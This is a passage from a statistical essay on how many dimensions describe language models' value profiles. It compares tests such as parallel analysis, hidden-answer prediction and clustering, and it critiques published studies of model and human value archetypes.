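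Pellert and colleagues measured the link between wording and human answers, so the claim that wording also shapes the dimensions of language models' answers is an inference. There is some evidence against a strong version of that claim. When Rozen and colleagues gave models the questionnaire without assigning them a character, the models mostly failed to reproduce the human pattern. Wording may have more influence when a prompt gives the model a value to emphasize and the model applies it to every item that sounds related.

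The 55% also reflects more than phrasing. People write about values that go together in similar terms, so an embedding model may learn real facts about human values from text. It may also have seen the questionnaire in training, since the items are freely available online. The researchers doubt this matters much, because they told the models nothing about the purpose of the analysis. They suggest the remaining 45% could reflect real differences between wording and human judgment, noise in people's answers, or biases in the training text.

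Rewording a question can also make a weak dimension look well supported. In the five-model example from the start, a second dimension had little value because it only restated the question about eating meat. If a researcher added "Is it wrong to eat beef?" and "Is it wrong to eat pork?", the models would probably split the same way on all three items. The second dimension would then seem to describe several items, although the researcher would have learned almost nothing new.

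### Shared values

Values that all models share add nothing to the count, as the torture example showed, and values that nearly all models share add very little. If a share $p$ of models answers yes to an item, the item's variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split but about 0.024 when one model in 40 disagrees. NOMINATE's 2.5% rule would discard an item on which only one of 43 models disagreed.

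This follows from the mathematics and applies to any set of models. The extent of agreement between real models is harder to determine. The average agreement in *Deep Value Benchmark* was 74%. On two-way choices, this could mean that every question split the models about 85 to 15, or that the models agreed completely on 48% of the questions and split evenly on the rest. In the second case, almost half of the questions would drop out of the analysis.

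Zhang and colleagues compared each model's distribution of answers with those of people in different countries, and measured a large component that the models share. About 92% of the squared distance between models and people came from a difference in their averages, and the rest from differences in spread. A PCA of the models alone subtracts the average model before looking for dimensions, so it would remove whatever part of the difference in averages the models have in common. The count of dimensions could therefore leave out what most distinguishes these models from people.

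Zhang and colleagues also describe the models as sharing a narrow core of values, but their own figures only partly support this. Hunyuan 7B was 0.41 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51, so the two must be at least 1.10 apart. That is about twice the average distance between people, 0.53, so models can share a shift away from people and still differ substantially from one another. The small spread that Zhang and colleagues report mostly reflects consistency within each model, since 11 of 21 models varied less across prompts than the least varied national population.

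Shared values may be the most important part of a profile. Suppose every model refuses to help poison a water supply. If a new model agreed to help, that difference would matter far more than its position on tax policy.

If models refuse the most divisive questions and researchers drop those items, the models would also look more alike and possibly simpler. This resembles party leaders keeping divisive bills from a vote in a legislature, but so far it is only an analogy. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* made the opposite selection by looking at scenarios with high disagreement, which is sensible for finding differences but leaves out much of what models share.

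### Distortions that add dimensions

Other problems, the most basic of which is noise, make the count too high. Two items that measure exactly the same thing should correlate at 1, but if half of the variance in each is noise, they correlate at only 0.5. A single dimension then captures 75% of the variation instead of all of it, and a researcher may add a second to account for the rest. Noise can also produce spurious components. If 40 models answered 46 questions by tossing coins, the largest component would still capture roughly 9% of the variation.

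The amount of noise depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 to match emojis to tweets five times at a low-randomness setting, and got inconsistent answers to over half of the questions. Choosing an emoji is subjective but has little to do with values. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, models' repeated ratings of values typically varied by less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

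With few models, chance can also make unrelated behaviors seem connected, so a study may count too few dimensions. Wang and colleagues initially found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores in seven models, which looked like a single trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Refusals can add dimensions if they depend on the topic. Suppose one developer's models decline questions about elections and another's decline questions about drugs. Each policy creates a pattern of missing or neutral answers unrelated to the positions the models would otherwise take. In actual tests, the number of usable answers varies widely. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer "as an LLM", several declined to take a position. In one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, the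 share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. For the model with the lowest share, counting every invalid output as safe instead of unsafe would raise its score by 61 percentage points.

The order of the answer options can produce a dimension of its own. If $b_i$ is model $i$'s tendency to choose the first option, and $o_j$ is +1 when "yes" comes first and −1 when it comes second, then

$$y_{ij} = v_{ij} + b_i o_j$$

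where $v_{ij}$ is the answer the model would give without this tendency. The last term adds one dimension, on which items load according to how the researcher arranged the options. If "yes" always comes first, the same bias looks like a general readiness to agree. The base version of Mistral Nemo, which Aldahoul and colleagues excluded for this reason, is an extreme case. The other three base models gave the same usual answer under both orders more than 85% of the time, so the problem can be severe in one model and minor in others.

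Differences in expressive style could have a similar effect. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), which collected 14,800 responses from ten models, warns that they could distort comparisons. If two models rank every value in the same order, but one uses the whole scale while the other stays near the middle, their scores differ along a dimension that reflects only how strongly each model expresses values.

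Another problem known from legislatures is that PCA splits a single sharp yes/no division into several components. This happens regardless of who answers, so it affects language models too. Opposition to the same item from both ends of the scale may also be a problem for models, but Duck-Mayr and Montgomery measured its effect in Congress, and applying it to language models is still an inference.

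## How can the number of dimensions be tested?

Some distortions lower the count of dimensions and others raise it, so a researcher can't rely on a single statistic. Combining several tests with different weaknesses is safer. In the invented example below, 40 models, four from each of ten developers, answer 200 yes-or-no items, 20 on each of ten topics. Its table of answers is about as large as those in several of the studies described earlier.

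### Purpose and tolerable error

Before collecting answers, the researcher should write down what the summary is for and how much error is acceptable. Different criteria can give different numbers of dimensions for the same data, so a researcher who hasn't done this can easily pick the criterion that supports the number they prefer.

Jackman fitted one- and two-dimensional ideal-point models to 486 roll calls from the US Senate of 1997–98. The second dimension raised the share of correctly classified votes from 87.78% to 88.62%, or 400 more votes out of 47,739. The two-dimensional model scored better on the Akaike criterion, and the one-dimensional model scored better on the Schwarz criterion. Both are standard scores that reward fit and penalize extra parameters, but the Schwarz penalty is larger. Yet 38 roll calls, including votes on trade agreements, ethanol and tobacco, were related only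 to the second dimension, and 26 of these had shown no clear relation to the single dimension of the simpler model.

Someone studying trade policy would need that dimension, though someone forecasting party-line votes could ignore it. It was also hard to estimate because the data alone didn't determine where it lay, so Jackman had to anchor it with two votes on NATO expansion.

The sample should also match the purpose. Testing a claim about current assistants requires a sample of current assistants, and testing a claim about values in general requires questions on a broad list of topics, not only those that look divisive.

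### How reliable are the answers?

If a model gives its usual answer to an item 90% of the time, no method can predict its individual answers to that item with more than 90% accuracy, because the best guess is always the usual answer.

Asking each item twice gives an estimate of this ceiling. If $q$ is the probability of the usual answer, two runs agree with probability

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

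so agreement of 82% implies a $q$ of 0.9. The formula assumes that all items are equally reliable, and more repeats allow a separate estimate for each item. The ceiling also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The majority answer over five runs matches the usual answer about 99% of the time when $q$ is 0.9, so a method could in principle predict it almost perfectly.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't show how much a model's answers change with the wording or the setup. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models the World Values Survey in three languages. The results depended significantly on whether the model reasoned before answering and on whether it always chose the most likely next word or sampled at random. The researcher in the example should therefore write each item in several wordings. If models' answers to any two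 wordings correlate at 0.5, an average over four wordings has a reliability of 0.8, by the formula for Cronbach's alpha given earlier. Zhao and colleagues checked their features with the two-part version of this formula and required a reliability of at least 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between two halves of the data.

The different wordings shouldn't be treated as 800 separate items in the table. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, warn of "bloated specifics", factors that appear only because items share similar phrasing. In the example, the table therefore holds one answer per model for each item, and the other wordings are used only to measure reliability. High reliability doesn't make an answer meaningful, since a model that answers yes to every item is also perfectly reliable.

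### Comparison with random data

In a PCA of standardized items, each item has a variance of 1, and a component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. With 200 items, the eigenvalues add up to 200, so a component with an eigenvalue of 20 captures 10% of the total variance. A common rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component captures more variance than a single item has.

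This rule fails badly when there are few respondents. Braeken and van Assen give the range in which the eigenvalues should fall when $J$ items are completely unrelated and $n$ respondents answer them:

$$\left(1-\sqrt{J/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{J/n}\right)^2$$

For 200 items and 40 models, $J/n$ is 5, and random answers should produce nonzero eigenvalues between about 1.5 and 10.5. Subtracting each item's average leaves 39 of these eigenvalues. All should exceed 1, so the Kaiser criterion would keep 39 dimensions even though the answers are random.

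Real studies have the same problem. Krakauer found a second eigenvalue of 1.88 among the newest models, which would pass the Kaiser criterion, but only four models in that group had complete scores, and a comparison with shuffled data couldn't confirm a second dimension. Maimon and colleagues used the criterion, together with a threshold of 85% of the variance, to choose eight factors. Random data of the same size, with 60 models and 44 tasks, would have eigenvalues of up to about 3.4, so the criterion can't rule out that some of the eight factors are noise. This doesn't prove that any are, because strong factors leave less variance for noise. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

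Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with one taken from random data. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, describes the usual version:

1. Shuffle the answers within each column separately. Every item keeps its share of yes answers, but the relations between items disappear.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat this many times.
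3. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

In the example, the first component would need an eigenvalue of about 11, or 5.5% of the variation.

Simulation studies have generally found parallel analysis more accurate than older rules. Dobriban proved that the method finds large factors when a table has many items and each factor affects more than a few of them. But it can miss smaller factors and factors that affect only a few items.

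It also undercounts dimensions that correlate with one another. Suppose that each of the ten topics in the example has its own dimension, with a loading of 0.5 on each of its 20 items, and that models' positions on any two topics correlate at 0.8. For $K$ topics with $J$ items each, loadings of $a$ and a correlation of $\rho$, Braeken and van Assen give the true eigenvalues as

$$\lambda_1 = 1+(J-1)a^2+(K-1)J\rho a^2, \qquad \lambda_2=\dots=\lambda_K = 1+(J-1)a^2-J\rho a^2$$

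Suppose value profiles have ten dimensions, and the true eigenvalues are 41.75 for the first and 1.75 for each of the other nine. With only 40 models, sampling error would inflate the second eigenvalue to somewhere between 8 and 9, but parallel analysis would require nearly 10 to count it as a dimension. Parallel analysis would therefore usually report one dimension instead of ten.

A strong first dimension makes this problem worse. Shuffling preserves each item's full variance, including the part that came from the first dimension, so the shuffled tables contain more noise than the real one. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes this sensitivity to large signals and a version of the test designed to avoid it. The basic remedy is to remove the strong dimension before testing for the next one. Braeken and van Assen's own method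 lowers the later thresholds to account for the dimensions already found, but it can't be used here because it requires more respondents than items, according to the software documentation *Empirical Kaiser criterion*.

Another way is to test whether neighboring eigenvalues differ by more than chance. If the second and third are equally large, there is little reason to keep one and drop the other. Potthoff's results show a clear gap between them in the 1967–68 Senate (p = 0.001). In the 1997–98 Senate, where Jackman's two criteria disagreed, the gap was just short of significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.054).

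### Predicting hidden answers

A summary that captures something real should predict answers that were not used to produce it. In the example, the researcher hides 800 of the 8,000 answers at random, which leaves an average of 180 visible answers per language model and 36 per item. The researcher then fits ideal-point models with one, two, three and more dimensions to the 7,200 visible answers and uses each to predict the hidden ones.

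With $n$ models, $m$ items and $D$ dimensions, there are $nD + m(D+1)$ numbers to estimate, as Jackman points out for roll calls. The results might look like this:

| Dimensions | Numbers estimated | Visible answers correct | Hidden answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess the majority) | 200 | 68% | 67% |
| 1 | 440 | 80% | 78% |
| 2 | 680 | 85% | 82% |
| 3 | 920 | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | 1,400 | 93% | 79% |

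Accuracy on visible answers tends to rise with more dimensions. With five dimensions, it exceeds the 90% ceiling, which means the model is fitting noise. Accuracy on hidden answers stops improving at two dimensions and then falls.

To allow for unreliable answers, we can adapt the APRE by replacing perfect accuracy with the ceiling:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{guessing}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{guessing}} = \frac{82-67}{90-67} \approx 65\%$$

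One dimension captures 48% of what is predictable in these answers, and two capture about two thirds. The remaining third is real variation, because the ceiling already accounts for noise. It could come from many small dimensions that 40 models are too few to estimate. The number of dimensions that predicts best is the number this sample can support, and the true number may be higher.

In the simulations of *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024), choosing the number of factors by prediction error on hidden data slightly outperformed parallel analysis. However, *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) reports that hiding too little data tends to lead to choosing too many dimensions, and hiding too much tends to lead to choosing too few.

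Accuracy also varies by chance. With 800 hidden answers, the standard error of an accuracy of 82% is about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point gain from a third dimension in a single split would be weak evidence that the dimension is needed. Repeating the split ten times, so that each answer is hidden once, reduces the effect of chance.

The main weakness is that hidden answers can be too easy to guess when questions resemble one another, like the earlier ones about beef and pork. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared language models with simple programs that predict people's survey answers from how similar the questions are in meaning, and the language models did not always do better. The researcher should include a similar baseline that predicts each hidden answer from the same model's answers to the most similar visible questions. If two dimensions don't predict the hidden answers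 better than this baseline, they may describe little more than the wording of the questionnaire.

### Models from the same family

All of these tests treat the 40 models as independent respondents, but models from one developer often share training data, methods and even earlier versions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) studied the one-word answers of 105 models in 96 categories, such as fruits and inventors. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family. The expected number would be about 43 if models in the same family were alike only in how often they gave unusual answers and how unusual those answers were.

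Resemblance reduces the amount of information in a sample. If groups contain $m$ members each, and a share $\rho$ of the variance lies between groups, the design effect is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of observations by this figure gives the effective sample size for estimating an average. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) applied this correction to 8,830 responses from Gemini models to 350 repeated prompts. With a $\rho$ of 0.171, the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones.

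The same correction applies to families of models. In the scores that Zhao and colleagues published for 78 models from 11 developers, about half of the variance in the planful factor lies between developers. After adjusting for the different number of models from each developer, the 78 models provide about as much information about that factor's average as 14 independent models would. In the 40-model example, a $\rho$ of 0.5 would reduce the effective sample size to 16.

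Similarity between models in the same family can make parallel analysis keep far too many dimensions. In the extreme case where the four models in each family are identical, the table would contain only ten different rows. Random differences between the ten families would then produce nine eigenvalues between about 12 and 30. Shuffling all 40 rows independently sets the first threshold at about 11 and the later ones lower, so the test would keep all nine dimensions. Moving each family's answers as a block during shuffling avoids this error. Counting repeated runs of one model as separate respondents would cause the same problem.

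Hidden answers are also easier to predict when the data include other models from the same family, because those models' visible answers are a guide to the hidden ones. A stricter test leaves out a whole family. The researcher estimates the items' loadings from the other 36 models, uses 100 answers from each omitted model to find its position, and predicts its other 100. Repeating this for all ten families shows whether the dimensions apply to developers whose models weren't used to estimate them.

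If a dimension disappears when one developer's models are left out, as the verbosity factor largely did in the 25-model questionnaire study, it may still describe a real difference, but the evidence for it comes from one independent case, however many models that developer contributed. Even after a family is left out, the remaining models aren't fully independent, because developers train on much of the same text.

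### Within blocs and across topics

The legislative simulations showed that a gap between blocs can hide other dimensions, so the tests should be repeated within blocs. Analyzing each developer separately would not help in the example, because four models can differ in at most three dimensions. A better option is to subtract each developer's average answer to every item from its models' answers, then analyze all 40 models together. This leaves 30 independent differences, and noise would produce eigenvalues of up to about 13. This method assumes that models differ in similar ways within every developer's family.

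Researchers who compare languages have the same problem, since related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses a hierarchical model that gives each language one component shared by its family and one specific to that language. One version of the model found a correlation between two grammatical features across families but couldn't determine whether they also correlated within families. Similarly, a correlation across developers doesn't show whether the same correlation holds among models from a single developer.

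Models can also be grouped into blocs by release period. Krakauer found that the first component of five ability tests explained 92% of the variance among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. These results agree with the earlier result from removing the time trend, but samples this small are weak evidence. Even if seven models had random scores on five tests, the first component would explain nearly half of the variance.

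Topics need a similar test. For the example, the researcher can hide all the answers of one family on one topic, which makes 80 cells. The other models' answers to that topic show how its items relate to the dimensions, and the omitted models' answers to the other nine topics show where those models stand. This is bi-cross-validation, the method of the 2009 study mentioned above. If $Y_{00}$ is the hidden block, $Y_{01}$ holds the same models' answers to other topics, $Y_{10}$ holds other models' answers to the same topic, and $Y_{11}$ holds the rest, the prediction is

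$$\hat Y_{00} = Y_{01}\left(Y_{11}^{(k)}\right)^{+}Y_{10}$$

where $Y_{11}^{(k)}$ is the best approximation of $Y_{11}$ with $k$ dimensions, and the plus sign stands for a matrix version of division.

In work on ability tests, Kearns found that capability scores built with PCA overfit the benchmarks used to create them. A statistical model that separated capabilities from model size and measurement error predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

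A test that leaves out a topic has to repeat every step of the analysis, including the selection of items. Zhao and colleagues did this for each kind of task in turn. Without the science tasks, nine of the 31 functional features no longer passed the filters. Without software engineering, the closest match to the original absolutist factor had a similarity of only 0.61, where 1 means identical. If they had kept the original list of features each time, the results would have looked more stable than they were.

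Even this test doesn't cover a question that no model has answered. The question's loadings are unknown, so predicting a model's answer from its position also requires a theory of how the question relates to the dimensions.

### Simulations with a known answer

The researcher still needs to use simulated data to check whether the whole procedure could have found more dimensions if they existed. The researcher generates artificial tables with 40 models and 200 items in which the true number of dimensions is one, two, three, five or ten. The tables should match the real study's families, gaps between blocs, reliability, missing answers and share of yes answers. The researcher then runs all the same tests on every artificial table.

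Suppose the procedure reports two dimensions for 90% of the tables that truly have two and for 60% of those that have ten. If it reports two for the real data, that result is only 1.5 times as likely with two true dimensions as with ten, which is weak evidence even if the result looks clear. If the procedure reported two for only 3% of the ten-dimensional tables, the result would be 30 times as likely with two as with ten.

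Another useful check is to simulate model families that differ only at random, with no shared dimensions. If the procedure still yields two or three dimensions, it is probably detecting similarities between models in the same family.

The results of a simulation depend on its assumptions. If every simulated model has the same chance of error on every item, the results may not hold for real models that answer erratically on some topics. A simulation may also assume that agreement with an item steadily rises or falls along a dimension, which is false when both extremes reject a compromise. Running simulations with different assumptions is more informative than running many with the same ones.

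### Different uses need different counts

*Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) notes that a well-known comparison judged methods by whether they found the correct number of factors, not by how well they recovered the underlying signal. These goals can require different choices, and practical uses differ even more.

One dimension may be enough to rank models, for example from permissive to cautious. If a single tendency makes the questionnaire's items correlate at just 0.1 on average, scores from two halves of 100 items each would still correlate at about 0.92. The ranking would be stable even though the dimension predicted individual answers poorly. Swapping neighboring models by mistake would rarely matter, and the researcher could ignore smaller dimensions unless they changed the order.

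Predicting answers on a new topic is a more demanding test, and average accuracy can hide a failure on one topic. If two dimensions predict 84% of answers on each of nine topics but only 60% on the tenth, the average is still 81.6%. Anyone using the two-dimensional summary for the tenth topic would need another dimension or a separate measurement. The accuracy on each omitted topic, especially the lowest, is therefore more relevant than the average.

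Tests for the number of dimensions can miss a rare but dangerous preference. Suppose that two of the 40 models would help conceal a serious crime, and that five items reveal this. Only 10 of the 8,000 answers are affected. A summary that got all ten wrong would lose 0.125 percentage points of accuracy, and a random set of 800 hidden answers would contain just one of them on average. The five items would correlate perfectly, but their component would have an eigenvalue of about 5, less than half of what noise produces in a table of this size. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) warns that predicting hidden blocks can also miss large components that affect very few cells. Adding dimensions until overall accuracy stops rising would therefore be a poor way to find such a preference. Finding it requires many questions about that behavior and a direct look at each model's answers.

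### Evidence for and against few dimensions

An accuracy of, say, 86% on hidden answers, when the ceiling is 90%, would strongly support a two-dimensional account for predicting answers. Accuracy should stay close to that level for omitted families and topics, and further dimensions should add less than the tolerance set at the start. The pattern should also hold among models from the same developer, and simulated tables with five or ten dimensions should rarely produce it.

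The two-dimensional account would be in doubt if a third, fourth and fifth dimension each improved predictions for model families and topics left out of the fit. It would also be in doubt if predictions from two dimensions fell well short of the ceiling, because reliable differences between models would then be unexplained. If two dimensions failed on only one or two topics, that would be a reason not to use the summary for those topics, but it could still be adequate for others.

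If simulated tables with ten dimensions usually give the same low count as a small sample of real models, that count is weak evidence that the models' values have few dimensions. The researcher then needs more independent model families, because adding versions of the same 40 models would barely increase the effective sample size.

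## Do models fall into clusters, and which choices decide the answer?

A researcher can sort models into groups instead of giving each one a position on a dimension. A cluster is a group of models whose answers are close to one another and separated by a gap from all the others. Models can fall anywhere along a dimension, but if they form clusters, few will fall between the groups.

### How clusters and dimensions imitate each other

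Suppose 40 models form two groups, and all the models in a group give identical answers. Every item then either gets the same answer from all 40 models or splits them into the same two groups, so a single PCA component captures 100% of the variation. This component looks like a perfect dimension, although no model falls between its two ends. In general, $g$ tight groups need at most $g-1$ dimensions.

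The reverse also happens. If models are spread evenly along a line and a researcher cuts the line into $k$ equal pieces, the differences between the pieces account for

$$1-\frac{1}{k^2}$$

of the variance. That is 75% for two pieces and 96% for five, although there are no groups at all. Cutting other distributions in half gives similar figures:

| True distribution | Variance between the two halves |
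|---|---|
| One bell curve | 64% |
| Two bell curves, averages 2 standard deviations apart | 68% |
| Even spread | 75% |
| Two bell curves, averages 4 standard deviations apart | 81% |

An even spread with no groups scores higher than two real groups that overlap. Checking whether the middle is empty is more informative, but it can miss real groups, because two equally large bell curves have separate peaks only if their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

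### Building a tree of models

Hierarchical clustering starts with every respondent as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. The merges form a tree, which the researcher cuts at some height to get a set of groups. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) built such trees from the probabilities that models gave to morally charged statements, with the distance between two models defined as 1 minus their correlation. GPT-2 was closely grouped with GPT-2 Large in one tree, but with a Gemma model from a different developer in another tree based on Pew survey questions.

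The choice of distance can change the groups even when the answers stay the same. Suppose three models rate four items as follows:

- **P:** 5, 4, 5, 4
- **Q:** 2, 1, 2, 1
- **R:** 4, 5, 4, 5

P and Q correlate perfectly, so their correlation distance is 0, while P and R are at the maximum distance of 2. By straight-line distance, P is 6 from Q but 2 from R. The two measures disagree because correlation distance compares the pattern of the models' ratings, while straight-line distance also counts how high the ratings are.

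A researcher who clusters models by repeatedly merging the two closest groups also needs a rule for measuring the distance between groups. For example, six models might lie at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6 on a line. If the distance between two groups is the distance between their nearest members, the last two groups left are the first five models and the sixth. If it is the distance between their farthest members, the last two groups are the first four models and the remaining two.

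Finally, someone must decide how many groups to keep. A common aid is the silhouette coefficient,

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is respondent $i$'s average distance to its own group and $b_i$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The maximum is 1. An even spread cut in half still averages about 0.63. The coefficient is also undefined for a single group, so comparing it across numbers of groups can never lead to the answer that there are no clusters.

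### The dispute over four personality types

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. They usually describe personality by positions on the Big Five traits, but in 2018 Martin Gerlach and colleagues reported four personality types among more than 1.5 million people who had filled in online questionnaires. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model,

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

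which describes the distribution of people as a sum of $K$ bell-shaped hills, each with its own size $\pi_k$, center $\mu_k$ and shape $\Sigma_k$. According to Ones and Wiernik, in *On “New” Personality Types*, the usual criteria suggested 13 hills. Gerlach's team kept only those that were denser than expected from randomized data. Four passed: "average", "reserved", "self-centered" and "role model". Two of them were fairly consistent across all four datasets, and the other two appeared in only three.

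Expectations about how many types were plausible played a part in this. Northwestern Engineering's *What's Your Type?* recounts that the team first brought 16 types to the psychologist William Revelle, who considered that number ridiculous and challenged them to refine the analysis. Revelle then became a co-author. The stricter test may still be good, but the researchers developed it after seeing a result they didn't believe.

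Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and colleagues reanalyzed one of the datasets and found that only 42% of respondents belonged to any of the four types. They urged practitioners to keep using dimensions, according to Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour*. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), Gerlach's team shared the concern about using the types in assessments too early but maintained that their findings were valid.

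In a commentary on the original study, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) showed how the types could arise without any clusters. They applied the same procedure to artificial data with a single, lopsided peak. The best fit used seven hills, and three of them passed as "meaningful". Only 45.5% of the artificial respondents belonged to one of these three, close to the 42% that Freudenstein and colleagues found in real people.

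Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019), replying to an earlier version of this commentary, accepted that the mechanism exists but argued that it couldn't explain all of their results. They divided people into 32 groups according to whether they scored above or below average on each trait. Three of the types fell in the five most overpopulated groups, and lopsided traits alone did not produce such large excesses.

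This reply is only partly convincing, because its simulation treated the traits as unrelated, and Katahira and colleagues had argued that false clusters arise only when traits are both lopsided and somewhat dependent on each other. Ordinary correlation can also create crowded combinations. If two traits follow a single bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.4, about 32% of people are above average on both, compared with 25% if the traits are unrelated. A fairer comparison would use simulated data with the same correlations and lopsidedness as the real data but no groups.

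The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Gerlach told Live Science, in *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*, that the types were like lumps in pancake batter and fell along a continuum. The number of clusters is also unsettled. *Personality types revisited* lists studies of more than 1,000 people that favored three, four or five, including one that found three in a German sample and four in an Australian one.

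### 106 models among five types of people

Zhang and colleagues applied clustering to values. They scored models and people on ten values from Schwartz's theory: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The scores came from 242 items in the World Values Survey. About 95,000 people had answered the survey once, while each of the 106 models answered every item in 625 imagined situations. The situations combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy.

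The researchers then clustered the people, not the models. They built a clustering tree from a sample of 20,000 respondents and chose five types, or archetypes, by inspecting the tree and checking the silhouette coefficient. They gave every other respondent the archetype of the most similar person in the sample, and labeled each model with its nearest archetype. The last column below counts the 22 models whose results they list individually.

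| Archetype | Share of people | Description in the text | Top three values in the results table | Listed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction | Power, universalism, conformity | 0 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation | Power, self-direction, universalism | 6 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten values | Self-direction, stimulation, universalism | 6 |
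| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction | Universalism, tradition, conformity | 0 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction | Stimulation, power, self-direction | 10 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the people as forming a broad, densely connected space, which sounds more like a smooth spread than five separate types. Two of the types may even be opposite ends of one dimension, since Quiet Conformists score low on everything and Dynamic Challengers score very high on several values. Part of that difference could come from how readily people give high ratings. Subtracting each person's average rating first would remove that part, and the five types might then look quite different.

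### How far models are from people

To compare a model with a human population, Zhang and colleagues used a distance that combines the difference in averages with the difference in spread. For a single value, it simplifies to

$$W^2=(\mu_{\text{model}}-\mu_{\text{people}})^2+(\sigma_{\text{model}}-\sigma_{\text{people}})^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that even from the country they most resembled. The finding that about 92% of the squared distance is a shift of the average doesn't imply that models and people are similarly varied. If the averages differ by 0.9, and the standard deviations are 0.10 for the model and 0.37 for people, the shift still accounts for 92%.

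The models tended to vary less than national populations, but a country's variance comes from differences between its citizens, while a model's comes from the same model answering in different situations. The closest human equivalent would be the variation in one person's answers across the same 625 situations, which the survey didn't measure.

The size of the shift also depends on scoring. The published formula for people averages the items for each value, while the formula for models adds some items and subtracts others. The resulting distances suggest that the two sets of scores ended up on a similar scale, but any remaining mismatch would look like a difference in values between people and models.

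### Why the map can exaggerate gaps

On the study's two-dimensional map, models appear as compact, separate groups at the edge of the human population. The researchers drew the map with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which is designed to keep each respondent near its closest neighbors from the full ten-dimensional space. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes UMAP and a related method, t-SNE, as balancing forces that pull points together and push them apart. This balance separates real clusters well, but it also partly determines the width of gaps on the map. With t-SNE, changing one setting can make the same data look more divided or more connected.

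These methods can also create gaps where there are none. When *EmbedOR* (2025) tested UMAP on images of handwritten digits, the map placed 1s far from 4s and 7s, even though some of these digits are easy to confuse. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) warns of spurious clusters and of results that change with the points' starting positions. t-SNE can also miss real clusters, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites well-clustered datasets where it did.

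Zhang and colleagues' own figures allow a rough check for five of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Distance from the human average, ten values | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 5.275 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 3.876 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | 4.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.066 | 5.032 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.138 | 4.728 |

Of the five models, GPT-4o is the closest to people on the ten values but the furthest from them on the map. The reversal isn't surprising, because the differences in the middle column are small and the two sets of figures may not use exactly the same prompts. But it does make distances on the map a poor guide to which model is more like people.

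This affects one of the study's main claims, that the leading closed models lie entirely beyond the human boundary. One of them, Doubao 1.5, is 0.536 from the human average on the ten values, almost the same as the typical distance between people (0.527). It could still lie in a direction where few people are found, but the map can't show that. By the study's measure of each listed model's "dispersion" on the map, the closed models are also more spread out than the open ones (0.159 against 0.110), although the text describes the closed ones as the most tightly packed.

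### Gemini and the "Conventional Authority" label

Zhang and colleagues say that an archetype's top three values are those with the highest average scores, and that they named the archetypes from these profiles. For two of the five archetypes, Curious Idealist and Driven Achiever, the values in the results table conflict with the description in the text. Achievement isn't among Driven Achiever's leading values in either place. The mismatch could be a labeling error, or some rankings could use another measure, so comparisons that use these two names are unreliable.

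"Conventional Authority" is easier to check, because both versions put power at the top. Six of the listed models are nearest to this archetype:

| Model | Top three values |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Doubao 1.5 | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction |
| Hunyuan 7B | Hedonism, power, benevolence |
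| Llama 3.2 3B | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism |

Only Hunyuan 7B has power among its top three values. Stimulation comes second for two others, although the archetype is defined by power and almost no stimulation. Gemini's top values are concern for all people and nature, pleasure, and the welfare of those close to it, which hardly suggest conventional authority.

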